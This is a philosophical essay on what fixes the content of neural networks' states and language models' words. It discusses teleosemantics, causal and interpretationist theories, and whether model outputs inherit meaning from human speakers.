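If a network's physical workings do not determine which standard its outputs should meet, the standard might be determined by one of three things philosophers have proposed: the history that shaped the system, the causes of its internal states, or the interpretation that makes the best sense of it as a whole. These proposals belong to *metasemantics*, the theory of what gives words or states their content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of "+". Semantics covers the fact that the sign means addition, and metasemantics might explain that fact by the way a community uses the sign.

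In her University of Milan doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic tests several such theories against requirements taken from Kripke. A theory must cover the right cases and allow for error without relying on anything that already has content. She concludes that theories based on causation, biological function or conscious experience all fail. She limits this conclusion to existing theories and allows that a new one might succeed.

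### Millikan's hoverflies

*Teleosemantics* is the view that a state's content depends on what the state was selected, trained or designed to do. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used it to answer the meaning sceptic. She starts from the idea that to mean addition by "+" is to have the purpose of adding. A person cannot acquire every purpose by stating it to herself, because the statement would need interpreting, and so would any further statement used to interpret it. Some purposes must therefore be unstated. Millikan takes these to be biological purposes, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Hearts also make noise, but pumping is their purpose, since animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

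Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly straight at a female but turns so as to intercept her. Since females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, geometry gives a rule for the turn. If her image lies *a* degrees from the centre of his retina and moves across it at *v* degrees per second, then

turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

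For an image 60° off centre moving at 100° per second, this gives a turn of 130° (60 − 10 − 180 = −130, where the minus sign shows the direction).

Suppose that no female has ever approached at an angle that made her image move clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. A rival "quoverfly" rule agrees with the real one except that under it the male does nothing at those speeds. It fits every successful chase in the history of the species. Millikan replies that no male ever caught a female *because* he followed a rule with that exception. We can explain his success equally well without the exception, just as we can explain why a red fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm by citing the fur and not the colour.

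She would say the same if every hoverfly had a blind spot at those speeds and stayed still. The insects' dispositions would then fit the quoverfly rule perfectly, but staying still never helped an ancestor to mate, so a male that stays still has failed to do what he is supposed to do. This gives Kripke a standard that a whole species can fall short of, which dispositions could not.

People are not born knowing how to add, so Millikan also needs purposes that come from learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will afterwards avoid anything that tastes of soap. Even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, this one acquires the purpose of avoiding it, because it has inherited a more general rule about food and illness. Arithmetic lessons would likewise give a child the purpose of adding, through very abstract inherited rules for forming concepts.

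Millikan's account is much less detailed for addition than for the hoverfly. She can state the hoverfly's rule, but she leaves psychologists to find the inherited rules that lead from lessons to addition. She also assumes that the quoverfly's exception is an added complication, and this holds only if some properties are more natural than others.

### What training selects for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the theory to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection and the function of a configuration of weights as its role in reducing the loss. The comparison is imperfect because mutations are random, while training changes weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but this difference seems harmless. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts exist, and an effect can likewise explain why a weight has its present value, whether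 the change was random or calculated.

By Millikan's reasoning, the function of the network that learned from sums of numbers below 57 is to add. Its weights took their final values because they produced sums, and the clause "and otherwise 5" played no part in any update. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 is therefore an error, even if the network always gives that answer.

A more modest rival, however, is that the network's function might be to add numbers below 57, with no function for larger ones. Millikan could call "below 57" another idle qualification, but it isn't always idle. Only 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers fall in that range, and a network could reach a low loss by storing the answer to each. It would then have succeeded partly because the numbers were small. What training selected for therefore depends partly on how the network produces its answers.

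Language models raise a harder problem, because their developers train them in stages with different aims. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further for a narrower goal, often by having people rate its answers and making highly rated answers more probable. They may also want it to be a reliable source of facts. Suppose the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The sentence is fluent but false, since the capital is Canberra, and whether it counts as an error depends on the model's function.

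| Candidate function | What makes an output correct | Is "Sydney" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | The model's probabilities match the way such texts continue | Not if "Sydney" is as probable in the model as in the texts |
| Win raters' approval | Raters would approve of the answer | Only if the raters would notice or check |
| State truths | The answer is true | Yes |

A little arithmetic brings out how far prediction can diverge from truth. Suppose that four in five of the training texts that begin this way continue with "Canberra" and the rest with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" the remainder, its average penalty is

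−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = 0.8. A model that is 99 per cent sure of the right answer has an average penalty of 0.93, while a model that reproduces the texts' error rate has one of only 0.50. Pre-training would push the better-informed model towards saying "Sydney" one time in five.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws the same contrast between the stages. Pre-training does not register a false output as false, whereas fine-tuning tends to select against false outputs because they are false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds that a function involving the world is hard to identify in pre-training and easier to identify in fine-tuning.

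### Truth or raters' beliefs

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case that training can give a model's states content about the world, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They set two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have persisted through selection or learning because carrying that information helped the system. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly, since the people who wrote the training text were perceiving and acting in the world. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from books in a similarly indirect way. For the second condition, they point mainly to fine-tuning for factual accuracy. If an internal state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers about Australia, its success depends on what Australia is actually like.

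They add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in a domain with strict rules. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces, because the positions determine which moves are legal. None of this requires the model to have a mind or understand language.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the second condition. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in text and annotations. This is a strong reply, because a rater rewards the answers she takes to be true, even when she is mistaken. Where her beliefs are correct, the rewards fit "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" equally well. Over the whole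 of training, her beliefs therefore explain the rewards at least as well as the truth does, and better wherever she made a mistake.

Millikan's theory offers a partial defence, because it allows one piece of behaviour to have several purposes. A male hoverfly turns in order to catch a female. When he darts after a distant bird, he makes the turn he is supposed to make but doesn't catch a female. Similarly, stating truths could be the normal means by which a model wins approval, and so one of the model's purposes, even though training rewards only the approval. But when a misinformed rater is pleased with "Sydney", the model has won approval without stating a truth, and its history doesn't settle which purpose determines whether the sentence is correct.

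Developers could replace the raters with a program that checks answers against a list. This would remove some human mistakes, but training would then select for whatever the program accepts, including any errors in the list.

### Properties that always occur together

Critics of teleosemantics raised this difficulty long before anyone applied it to language models. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint from 1990 that an appeal to function leaves content indeterminate. Papic illustrates the problem with Fred Dretske's example of bacteria that contain tiny magnetic sensors. Oxygen is toxic to these bacteria, and they avoid it by following the Earth's magnetic field. Those in the southern hemisphere swim south, and those in the northern hemisphere swim north. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the northern hemisphere, it keeps swimming south and dies.

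The moved bacterium's sensor seems to have wrongly represented oxygen-free water as lying to the south, but its function may instead have been to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which it did perfectly. While natural selection was at work, the field and the oxygen-free water lay in the same direction, so both descriptions fit that history equally well and differ only on whether the moved bacterium's sensor made an error.

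A model in use can be in the same position as that bacterium. Suppose the board-game model has a state that, in correctly recorded games, is active whenever a black piece is on a certain square. The list of moves in such a game fixes the positions of the pieces, so the state might represent the board or some feature of the list. If a player knocks a piece onto another square and nobody records it, the state would be incorrect as a representation of the board but correct as a representation of the list. Nothing in training favoured either interpretation, because the board and the list never differed. A developer could add games in which they do differ, but other pairs of properties would still coincide.

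According to Papic, no attempt to remove this indeterminacy has won general acceptance among philosophers. She cites Karl Bergman, who recommends living with it because it is well behaved and fairly contained. That may be right about a frog, since it makes little practical difference whether its visual states represent flies or small nutritious things. It is less reassuring about a chatbot, because people want to rely on its answers precisely where raters' beliefs might differ from the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states might match no human concepts at all, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike those that shaped ours.

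Appealing to history also has the odd consequence that two identical systems can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a human being by chance. On the classical version of teleosemantics, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, because nothing selected his internal states. Likewise, on this view, a model whose weights were random numbers that happened to match a trained model's would give the same answers as the trained model, but those answers would have no content.

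Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend a gentler version from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which Swampman starts to acquire content once he learns from feedback. The random file would still have no content if nobody ever trained it further. This consequence is strange but not absurd, since a banknote also differs from a perfect forgery only in its history. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that the standard cannot be identified from the weights alone.

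### What the designers wanted

Function can come from design as well as selection. A thermostat's display can state a truth about the temperature, although the thermostat has no intentions, because somebody designed it to do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this comparison to language models. On its account, a model uses its training text only as data about word sequences, so it does not take over what the original writers were referring to. The model's sentences can still be true or false, because its designers meant it to answer queries with true sentences and largely succeeded.

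On this view, the "Sydney" sentence is an error, however common it was in the training text and however much raters liked it. The view also covers the small network, because engineers who wanted a general adding machine thereby ruled out both quus and the function that stops at 57.

Intentions and selection can give a network different functions. If the engineers had wanted a quus machine, they could have used the same training examples. The network's function would then be addition by Millikan's reasoning and quus by the engineers' intentions. People's intentions can also conflict. A company may want answers that keep customers coming back, its engineers may want true answers, and a novelist may want dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. The wrong answer "Sydney" would then be correct by the novelist's standard.

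Designers' intentions are also easier to attach to a whole system than to its parts. The designers wanted the system to give true answers, but they did not choose what each internal state should represent and usually did not know which states would form.

The proposal fails Papic's test of circularity as an answer to Kripke, because it relies on intentions that already have content. Someone who grants that people have determinate intentions can still use it. The question of which standard applies to the network then becomes an ordinary one about who wanted what and whose wishes count.

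### The disjunction problem

Causal theories don't appeal to purposes. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a unit in an image classifier becomes active when the classifier receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives certain patches of computer-generated noise that look like nothing in particular to a person. We want to say that the classifier mistakes the noise for a dog, but the noise is also one of the causes of the unit's activity. The theory therefore gives no reason to deny that the unit represents *dog or dog-like noise* and is correct in both cases.

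This is Fodor's *disjunction problem*. It resembles Kripke's problem because "dog or noise", like quus, is an odd content that turns every apparent mistake into a success. Landau and Keren give a similar case in which a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs usually cause.

In 1981 Dretske tried to make the causal theory precise by using probability. A signal r carries the information that a source s is F, for a receiver with background knowledge k, when

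P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Suppose that dogs cause 990 of every 1,000 activations of the unit and noise causes the other 10. The probability of a dog, given an activation, is then 0.99. The theory requires a probability of 1, so the unit carries the information that there is a dog or noise, but not that there is a dog. If we relax the requirement to 0.99, "dog" qualifies and error becomes possible. But "dog or noise" and "animal or noise" also qualify, so the theory fails to pick out one content.

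The unit might also represent the picture itself. A classifier with fixed weights activates the unit for a fixed set of pixel patterns, so whenever the unit activates, the input belongs to that set. If the unit represents membership in that set, it can never be wrong. Philosophers use the term *distality problem* for the choice between the dog, the light it reflects and the resulting pixels.

Dretske's remedy was to let content form during a learning period. If only dogs caused an activation during that period, its content is "dog", and later activations caused by other things are mistakes. Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from what comes after. He also argued that if the thing that later caused a mistake had turned up during learning, it would presumably have caused the same activation and become part of the content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation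 Genesis* (Wu, 2026) makes a related objection, that the learning period assumes a system already organised to use the signal.

The objection that no clear line separates learning from later use has less force against a classifier than against a person, because engineers know exactly when they stopped changing the weights. The two cases also differ in what would have happened if the noise had appeared during training. For the classifier, somebody would have labelled the noise "not a dog", and the training procedure would have adjusted the weights to stop the unit responding to it. The unit's response to the noise therefore counts as a mistake, but only because the causal theory's standard comes from the judgement of the person who wrote the labels.

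Agreement between models does not pick out one standard either. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models grow more alike internally, across different designs and kinds of data, because they are all approximating the same reality. Their evidence is that the models increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren answer that such similarity cannot determine what any state represents. Two classifiers that both group the noise with the dogs agree completely, but the disjunction problem still arises for each. They also cite a 2026 analysis in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once researchers allowed for bigger models producing more matches by chance.

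Papic finds the same problem in causal theories of how words first get their reference. Suppose Adam points at an elephant and announces a name for it. Max Deutsch has argued that the name refers to the property that was causally relevant to this act of naming. Papic replies that several things were causally relevant, including Adam's intention to name something. A theory that needs exactly one cause therefore needs a way to select it.

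### Radical interpretation

Interpretationists look for the missing fact in the system as a whole. In 1974 the American philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind or language. The task of *radical interpretation* is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson, who had named the project a year earlier, allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. *Interpretationism* is the theory of content on which Karl means whatever the best overall solution to this task attributes to him.

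Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's interpreter for computers. The interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter uses all these facts to work out the system's goals, judgements and other attitudes. Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually build a "thought logging" program that lists these attitudes as the system runs. Lewis's interpreter was imaginary because nobody knows a brain in such detail, but engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network. If two interpretations remain equally good after the interpreter has used all the facts, the problem is indeterminacy and not a shortage of evidence.

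Even with all the facts, we need a theory of which facts determine which contents, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one. He thinks that information is a good guide to the content of perception but works less well for abstract concepts such as addition. How a system uses a state is a better guide to those concepts, but it often leaves many indeterminacies.

When two interpretations fit a model's answer equally well, more of its behaviour can sometimes decide between them. Chalmers describes a principle on which a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. On this principle, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital might want to tell the truth and have a false belief about Australia, or it might have the right belief and want to say what people usually say. These interpretations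 lead us to expect different behaviour elsewhere. To test them, an interpreter could ask the model which city the Australian parliament meets in, or ask it to mark a quiz on capitals in which someone has written "Sydney".

The small network is a harder case because it can be interpreted as meaning plus and getting larger numbers wrong, or as meaning quus and always being right. If the best interpretation were simply the one that makes the system correct most often, it would be quus. To prefer plus, an interpreter has to hold that attributing such an odd function is worse than attributing many mistakes, which amounts to a preference for simplicity.

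That preference may not separate every pair of interpretations. The two-digit adding network gives the sum, or the sum plus one if we relabel its digits. It makes no mistakes on either reading, and the two functions are about equally simple. Nothing in the network itself seems to favor one reading, so only the way people use the digits could decide between them.

Papic does not examine interpretationism, but her demand for a theory that avoids circularity also applies to it. If the best interpretation is the one that human interpreters would choose, their own thoughts must already have determinate content. Interpretationists can avoid this by holding that which interpretation is best is an objective matter that doesn't depend on any actual interpreter, but they must then explain what the criteria are and why they are the right ones.

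### Conscious experience

Some philosophers have responded to the failures of causal and functional theories by trying to explain content through consciousness. Theories of *phenomenal intentionality* hold that at least some mental states have their content because of what it is like to be in them. Papic quotes Terry Horgan and George Graham, who argue that there is a determinate fact about what you are thinking because there is something it is like to think it. On this view, people could determinately mean plus, but a network that felt nothing could not, even if it gave the same answers.

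Papic's objection depends on an ambiguity in "what an experience is like". When someone looks at a white wall at different times of day, the raw feel of the experience changes with the light, but the wall seems white throughout. How the wall *seems* can be mistaken, since it might really be yellow. But an experience in which the wall seems white already represents the wall, so using it to explain how anything comes to represent would be circular. The raw feel avoids this circularity, but it is not correct or incorrect about anything. Kripke had asked how a special headache that came with every thought of "+" could help anyone decide between the answers 125 and 5.

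Papic argues that likeness is not representation, so a reddish feel's likeness to red things does not show that the feel is correct when something red causes it. She borrows Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a recognisable outline of Winston Churchill in the sand without depicting anyone.

She also argues that these theories contradict themselves. If the colours in a long row of samples change gradually enough, a viewer will report no difference between neighbours. Phenomenal theories rely on introspection, so they must accept the viewer's report that each pair of neighbouring experiences has the same content. It follows that the experiences of the first and last samples also have the same content, but the viewer can see that one sample is, say, red and the other orange.

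A defender could answer the charge of circularity by treating content as a basic feature of experience and declining to explain it. This resembles Boghossian's position that content does not reduce to anything else, which Papic sets aside without trying to refute. This answer would allow people to have determinate content that networks lack, but it would not explain the difference. It is also most persuasive for colours and shapes. It is less persuasive for addition, because a person has the experience of thinking of addition, whatever that is like, without going through the infinitely many sums on which plus and its rivals could differ.

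## Whether a model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers

Most theories of content start from a system's internal states and explain what they represent. A language model's outputs allow a different approach, because they consist of words people already use. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" had a meaning in English before any model produced it, and perhaps the model's copy has the same meaning.

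Philosophers distinguish what a sentence means in a language from what its producer means by it. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green) describes a neighbour who admires a wolfhound but mistakenly calls it a "deerhound". Her word refers to deerhounds, although she is talking about the wolfhound. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then carries out a test, it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

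One can therefore deny that a language model means anything by its sentences and still hold that the sentences have their usual meanings. Green complains that critics often overlook this when they conclude that a model's text is meaningless because the model has no intention to communicate. That conclusion doesn't follow without a further argument.

### The argument from intentions

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye supply such an argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. It has two premises:

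1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she sees an animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. They expect most people to judge that her statement is false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though the circumstances favour the other meaning.

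Their example, "Malik is quite tall," leaves the comparison unstated. Malik is a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. The average for his age is 102 to 109 cm, a figure they take from ChatGPT, so the sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general. When Sita says it, her intention determines which comparison is meant. They argue that if a model output the sentence and no user had mentioned Malik, nothing would determine this.

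These cases alone don't show that the outputs mean nothing. Suppose a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" about a window with nothing in it. The sentence is false whether "bat" means the animal or the club, so it has some content, though it is indeterminate which of the two "bat" means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the stronger conclusion by arguing that every expression needs an intention behind it. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and any string could mean indefinitely many things in different possible languages. Conventions attach meanings to strings, but they vary between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. So even an unambiguous word has a meaning only if something settles which language its producer is using, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the producer's attitudes can do this.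 These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention to talk about the animal is just the role that the first concept plays in producing her words.

For the second premise, they point to how models process text. A model receives numbered tokens, which need not match meaningful units, and the same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about subway trains, whereas a model calculates which token is likely to come next.

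That last contrast is weaker than it looks, because it compares Sita's thoughts with the model's arithmetic. A description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention trains either. Supporting the premise requires a reason to think that no higher-level description of the model, in terms of places and routes, would be correct.

### Whether "bat" always has the same vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make the testable claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

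This is true when the word enters the network. The model looks up each token in a table that gives it one starting vector, called an embedding. Jumbly Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems stopped there, so that "bank" had one vector for rivers and finance alike. A transformer goes on to replace each vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from the text around it:

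new vector for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from word j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that word j receives when the model updates word i. The weights used to update each word add up to 1. The model repeats this step in each layer.

In a simplified model with two numbers per word, the first number measures association with animals and the second measures association with sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "pitcher" as (0, 2), and the model averages the vector for "bat" with that of one neighbour. The new vector for "bat" is (1.5, 0.5) next to "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) next to "pitcher". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, few of which have such convenient labels.

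Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the senses of "racket". Words like "tennis" and "serve" push the vectors for some occurrences in one direction, while "din" and "banging" push others in a different direction. They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 which found that the vectors in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, distinguish between senses of a word.

The claim that the vector never varies is therefore wrong beyond the first step, though a chatbot's vector for a word doesn't vary with the text that follows it. BERT uses the words on both sides, but a chatbot writes from left to right, and each vector draws only on earlier text. If "A bat is stuck in the window" opens a text, only "A" comes before "bat", and it fits both senses. Usually the earlier text gives more context, as in one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own examples, where a chatbot answers a question about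 flying mammals by mentioning bats. They hold that no fact determines what "bat" means even there, although the network's state would differ from its state in a conversation about baseball.

They can reply that a difference between vectors is not enough to make a difference in meaning. The network may sort its uses of "bat" into two groups, but this does not make one group about animals, because vectors can be interpreted in as many ways as words can. That seems right. If the output is English, the network's state can help determine which of two English words it contains, but something else has to make the output English.

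### Names and the people who passed them on

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the history of the words to address whether a model's words refer. They rely on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article that says, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts the news to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only substantive belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel, yet he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because the article belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their tracks would have no such connection to him.

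Other words get their meaning through *deference* to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they use it for the trees that experts call elms.

A model that learned "Peano" from the same article would have acquired the word from the same chain. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's lack of experience with Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose history matters, since members might need to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as others do. They end with Izzy, an imagined man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to the objection that models are cut off from the world, but it does less to show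 that intentions are unnecessary, because Izzy presumably has them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Kripke, who developed the idea of such chains, required the listener at each link to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so is not referring to the emperor.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that the names in a model's text generally refer to the same things as ours, even assuming that models have no mental states. On his account, when a person first learns a name, an intention connects her use of it to earlier uses. After that, she uses the name more or less automatically, and it is enough that she doesn't decide to use it differently. Koch argues that training can make the initial connection in a model, because engineers design models to use words as the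 training texts use them.

This continuity can break when a user gives a name a new referent. If a user asks a chatbot to write about an aardvark called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark for the rest of the story. Koch could say that the name then has a new chain, which starts with the user, but the design of the training process would no longer explain which Napoleon the text is about.

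Green disputes Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts do. Models learn statistical patterns among vectors, and people probably don't. A text may also record someone describing a red ball in front of her, and a model without perception cannot describe what is in front of it. This example is weaker now that many models accept images. The objection counts more against Koch's wording than against his argument, because Luke and a historian of mathematics both refer to Peano even though they use "Peano" very differently.

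Green's own proposal draws on J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is the act of producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who speaks no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings, including "if" and "all" as well as names.

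Grammar alone cannot do all of this. Both words spelled "bat" are countable nouns that fit into the same places in a sentence, and two languages could share a grammar even if every word differed in meaning. The speaker's sentence is presumably Swahili because he learned it, directly or indirectly, from people who speak Swahili. Green's account therefore also seems to need a history of use.

### New sentences and new names

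Inheritance is easiest to understand when a machine copies whole sentences. A photocopy of a page containing the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Models mostly write new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald ask in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* how these could get their meaning from old ones.

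They start with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program put together a true sentence about Shakespeare, the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like writing made by the wind. Another program swaps the names in a complete sentence and might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

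Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve what they call *intelligibility*. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this proposal, the words in a new sentence inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the process that combines the words preserves what makes them intelligible together.

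Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the inheritance view with an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If a community had written the very same texts in English*, training would have produced the same weights. They infer that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the page was in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The example does establish that a model's language depends on the people it learned from and not on its weights alone, but a defender of inheritance can accept this.

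New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to the revolutionary leader Robespierre. But if nobody in the training data called him that, the model cannot have inherited the reference from earlier uses.

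Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of four groups of people could supply the reference, and find a difficulty with each. Raters might supply it through their feedback, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models trained without such feedback could also do the task. The model's creators might supply it, but another team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user might, but a random process could have generated the same prompt. Readers are the most promising candidates, but they can also find meaning where there is none. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

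The simplest explanation would be that the model itself intends to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can accept this if it explains the model's behaviour well.

Stone and Stojnić think no intention is needed. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but has misremembered history and means Paul Barras, another politician of the period. Stone and Stojnić judge that the text would still be about Robespierre, because the description fits him. This works as long as the description fits only one person. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the paragraph had left out the paranoia, it might have fitted both men about equally well. Then either something in the model would have to select one of them, or the name's reference would be indeterminate.

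### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić's wider argument starts from three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, meaningful text requires intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for text produced by people as well as by machines.

Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence from slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to talk about rats, but her word still means rats, and in a quiz she would lose the point. Stone and Stojnić attribute this to the process of speaking, in which the speaker's brain selects an item from its store of words, and this item has a history that goes back to the coining of the word. The "racket" used in tennis goes back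 to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. They argue that models likewise store and select items acquired from human uses.

This is strong evidence against requiring a separate intention for every word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might reply that "rats" has its usual meaning because the speaker at least intended to speak English. But that reply relies on a general intention, whereas their argument about "bat" depends on a specific one. Sita's case doesn't favor either theory. She intended to talk about an animal, and her brain presumably selected the word for the animal, so both theories predict that what she said was false.

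Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence lists two similar things done to him. They argue that linguistic rules assign the pronoun its referent once the relation between the two clauses is clear. Even if they are right, something must determine that relation. When a person speaks, what determines it might be part of the process that produces the sentence. A chatbot would need some corresponding internal difference, and they do not identify one for this case.

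Grindrod also defends meaning without intentions, but he starts from theories of language rather than theories of mind. He argues that because words belong to a language that already exists, a system could use them meaningfully even if its internal states represented nothing. He applies Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name, from the consumers, who pick up the name from the producers. Grindrod holds that on this account a model can use names meaningfully but cannot be a producer. He also applies Millikan's teleosemantics, on which words have functions of their own that explain why people keep reproducing them. A word's function would therefore not have to come from the model's training.

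### How much of the meaning is determinate

All these accounts give a model's words some meaning, but they differ in how much they settle.

| Source of meaning | Defenders | What it settles | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A community's history of use | Mandelkern and Linzen | "Peano" refers to Peano, if the model belongs to the community | Words that different communities use differently |
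| A chain of uses that training continues | Koch | Familiar names keep their usual reference | Names that several people share |
| Sensitivity to grammar | Green | The outputs are words with their usual meanings | Ambiguous words without a helpful context |
| Copied words in intelligible combinations | Lederman and Mahowald | New sentences made of familiar words have meanings | What new names refer to |
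| Selection of words and rules of discourse | Stone and Stojnić | Which word the model produced, and what its pronouns refer to | Sentences whose clauses could be related in several ways |

Most of these authors accept some indeterminacy. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that a model may belong to many communities, because its training text comes from many, and that this could leave a great deal unsettled. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. Green considers a model whose training text often uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The context will usually show which man a sentence is about. Where it doesn't, he thinks there may be no fact about which one it is. He does not regard this as an objection, since people sometimes use words ambiguously without noticing.

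One way to avoid this result is to let the main source of a name in the training data fix its reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye criticise this proposal using the example of a shared name. If the main source of "Muhammad" were the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot that told a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The conversation is clearly a better guide to reference here, because this use of the name came from the customer or his bank.

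Inherited meaning settles whether a model's sentences are true in many ordinary cases. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false in English, whether training gave the model the function of predicting text, pleasing raters or stating truths. But the model may not have made an error by a standard of its own, just as an actor makes no mistake by delivering a false line that the script requires.

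Inherited meaning has a more limited effect on systems that don't produce sentences. If a language model outputs "68 + 57 = 5" and its signs have their usual meanings, it has produced a false equation. The small adding network outputs only "5". Even if this numeral refers to the number five, it is neither true nor false by itself. It can be wrong only as an answer to a question, which the designers or users must supply. The same applies to a classifier that outputs a label.

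### Correction and retraining

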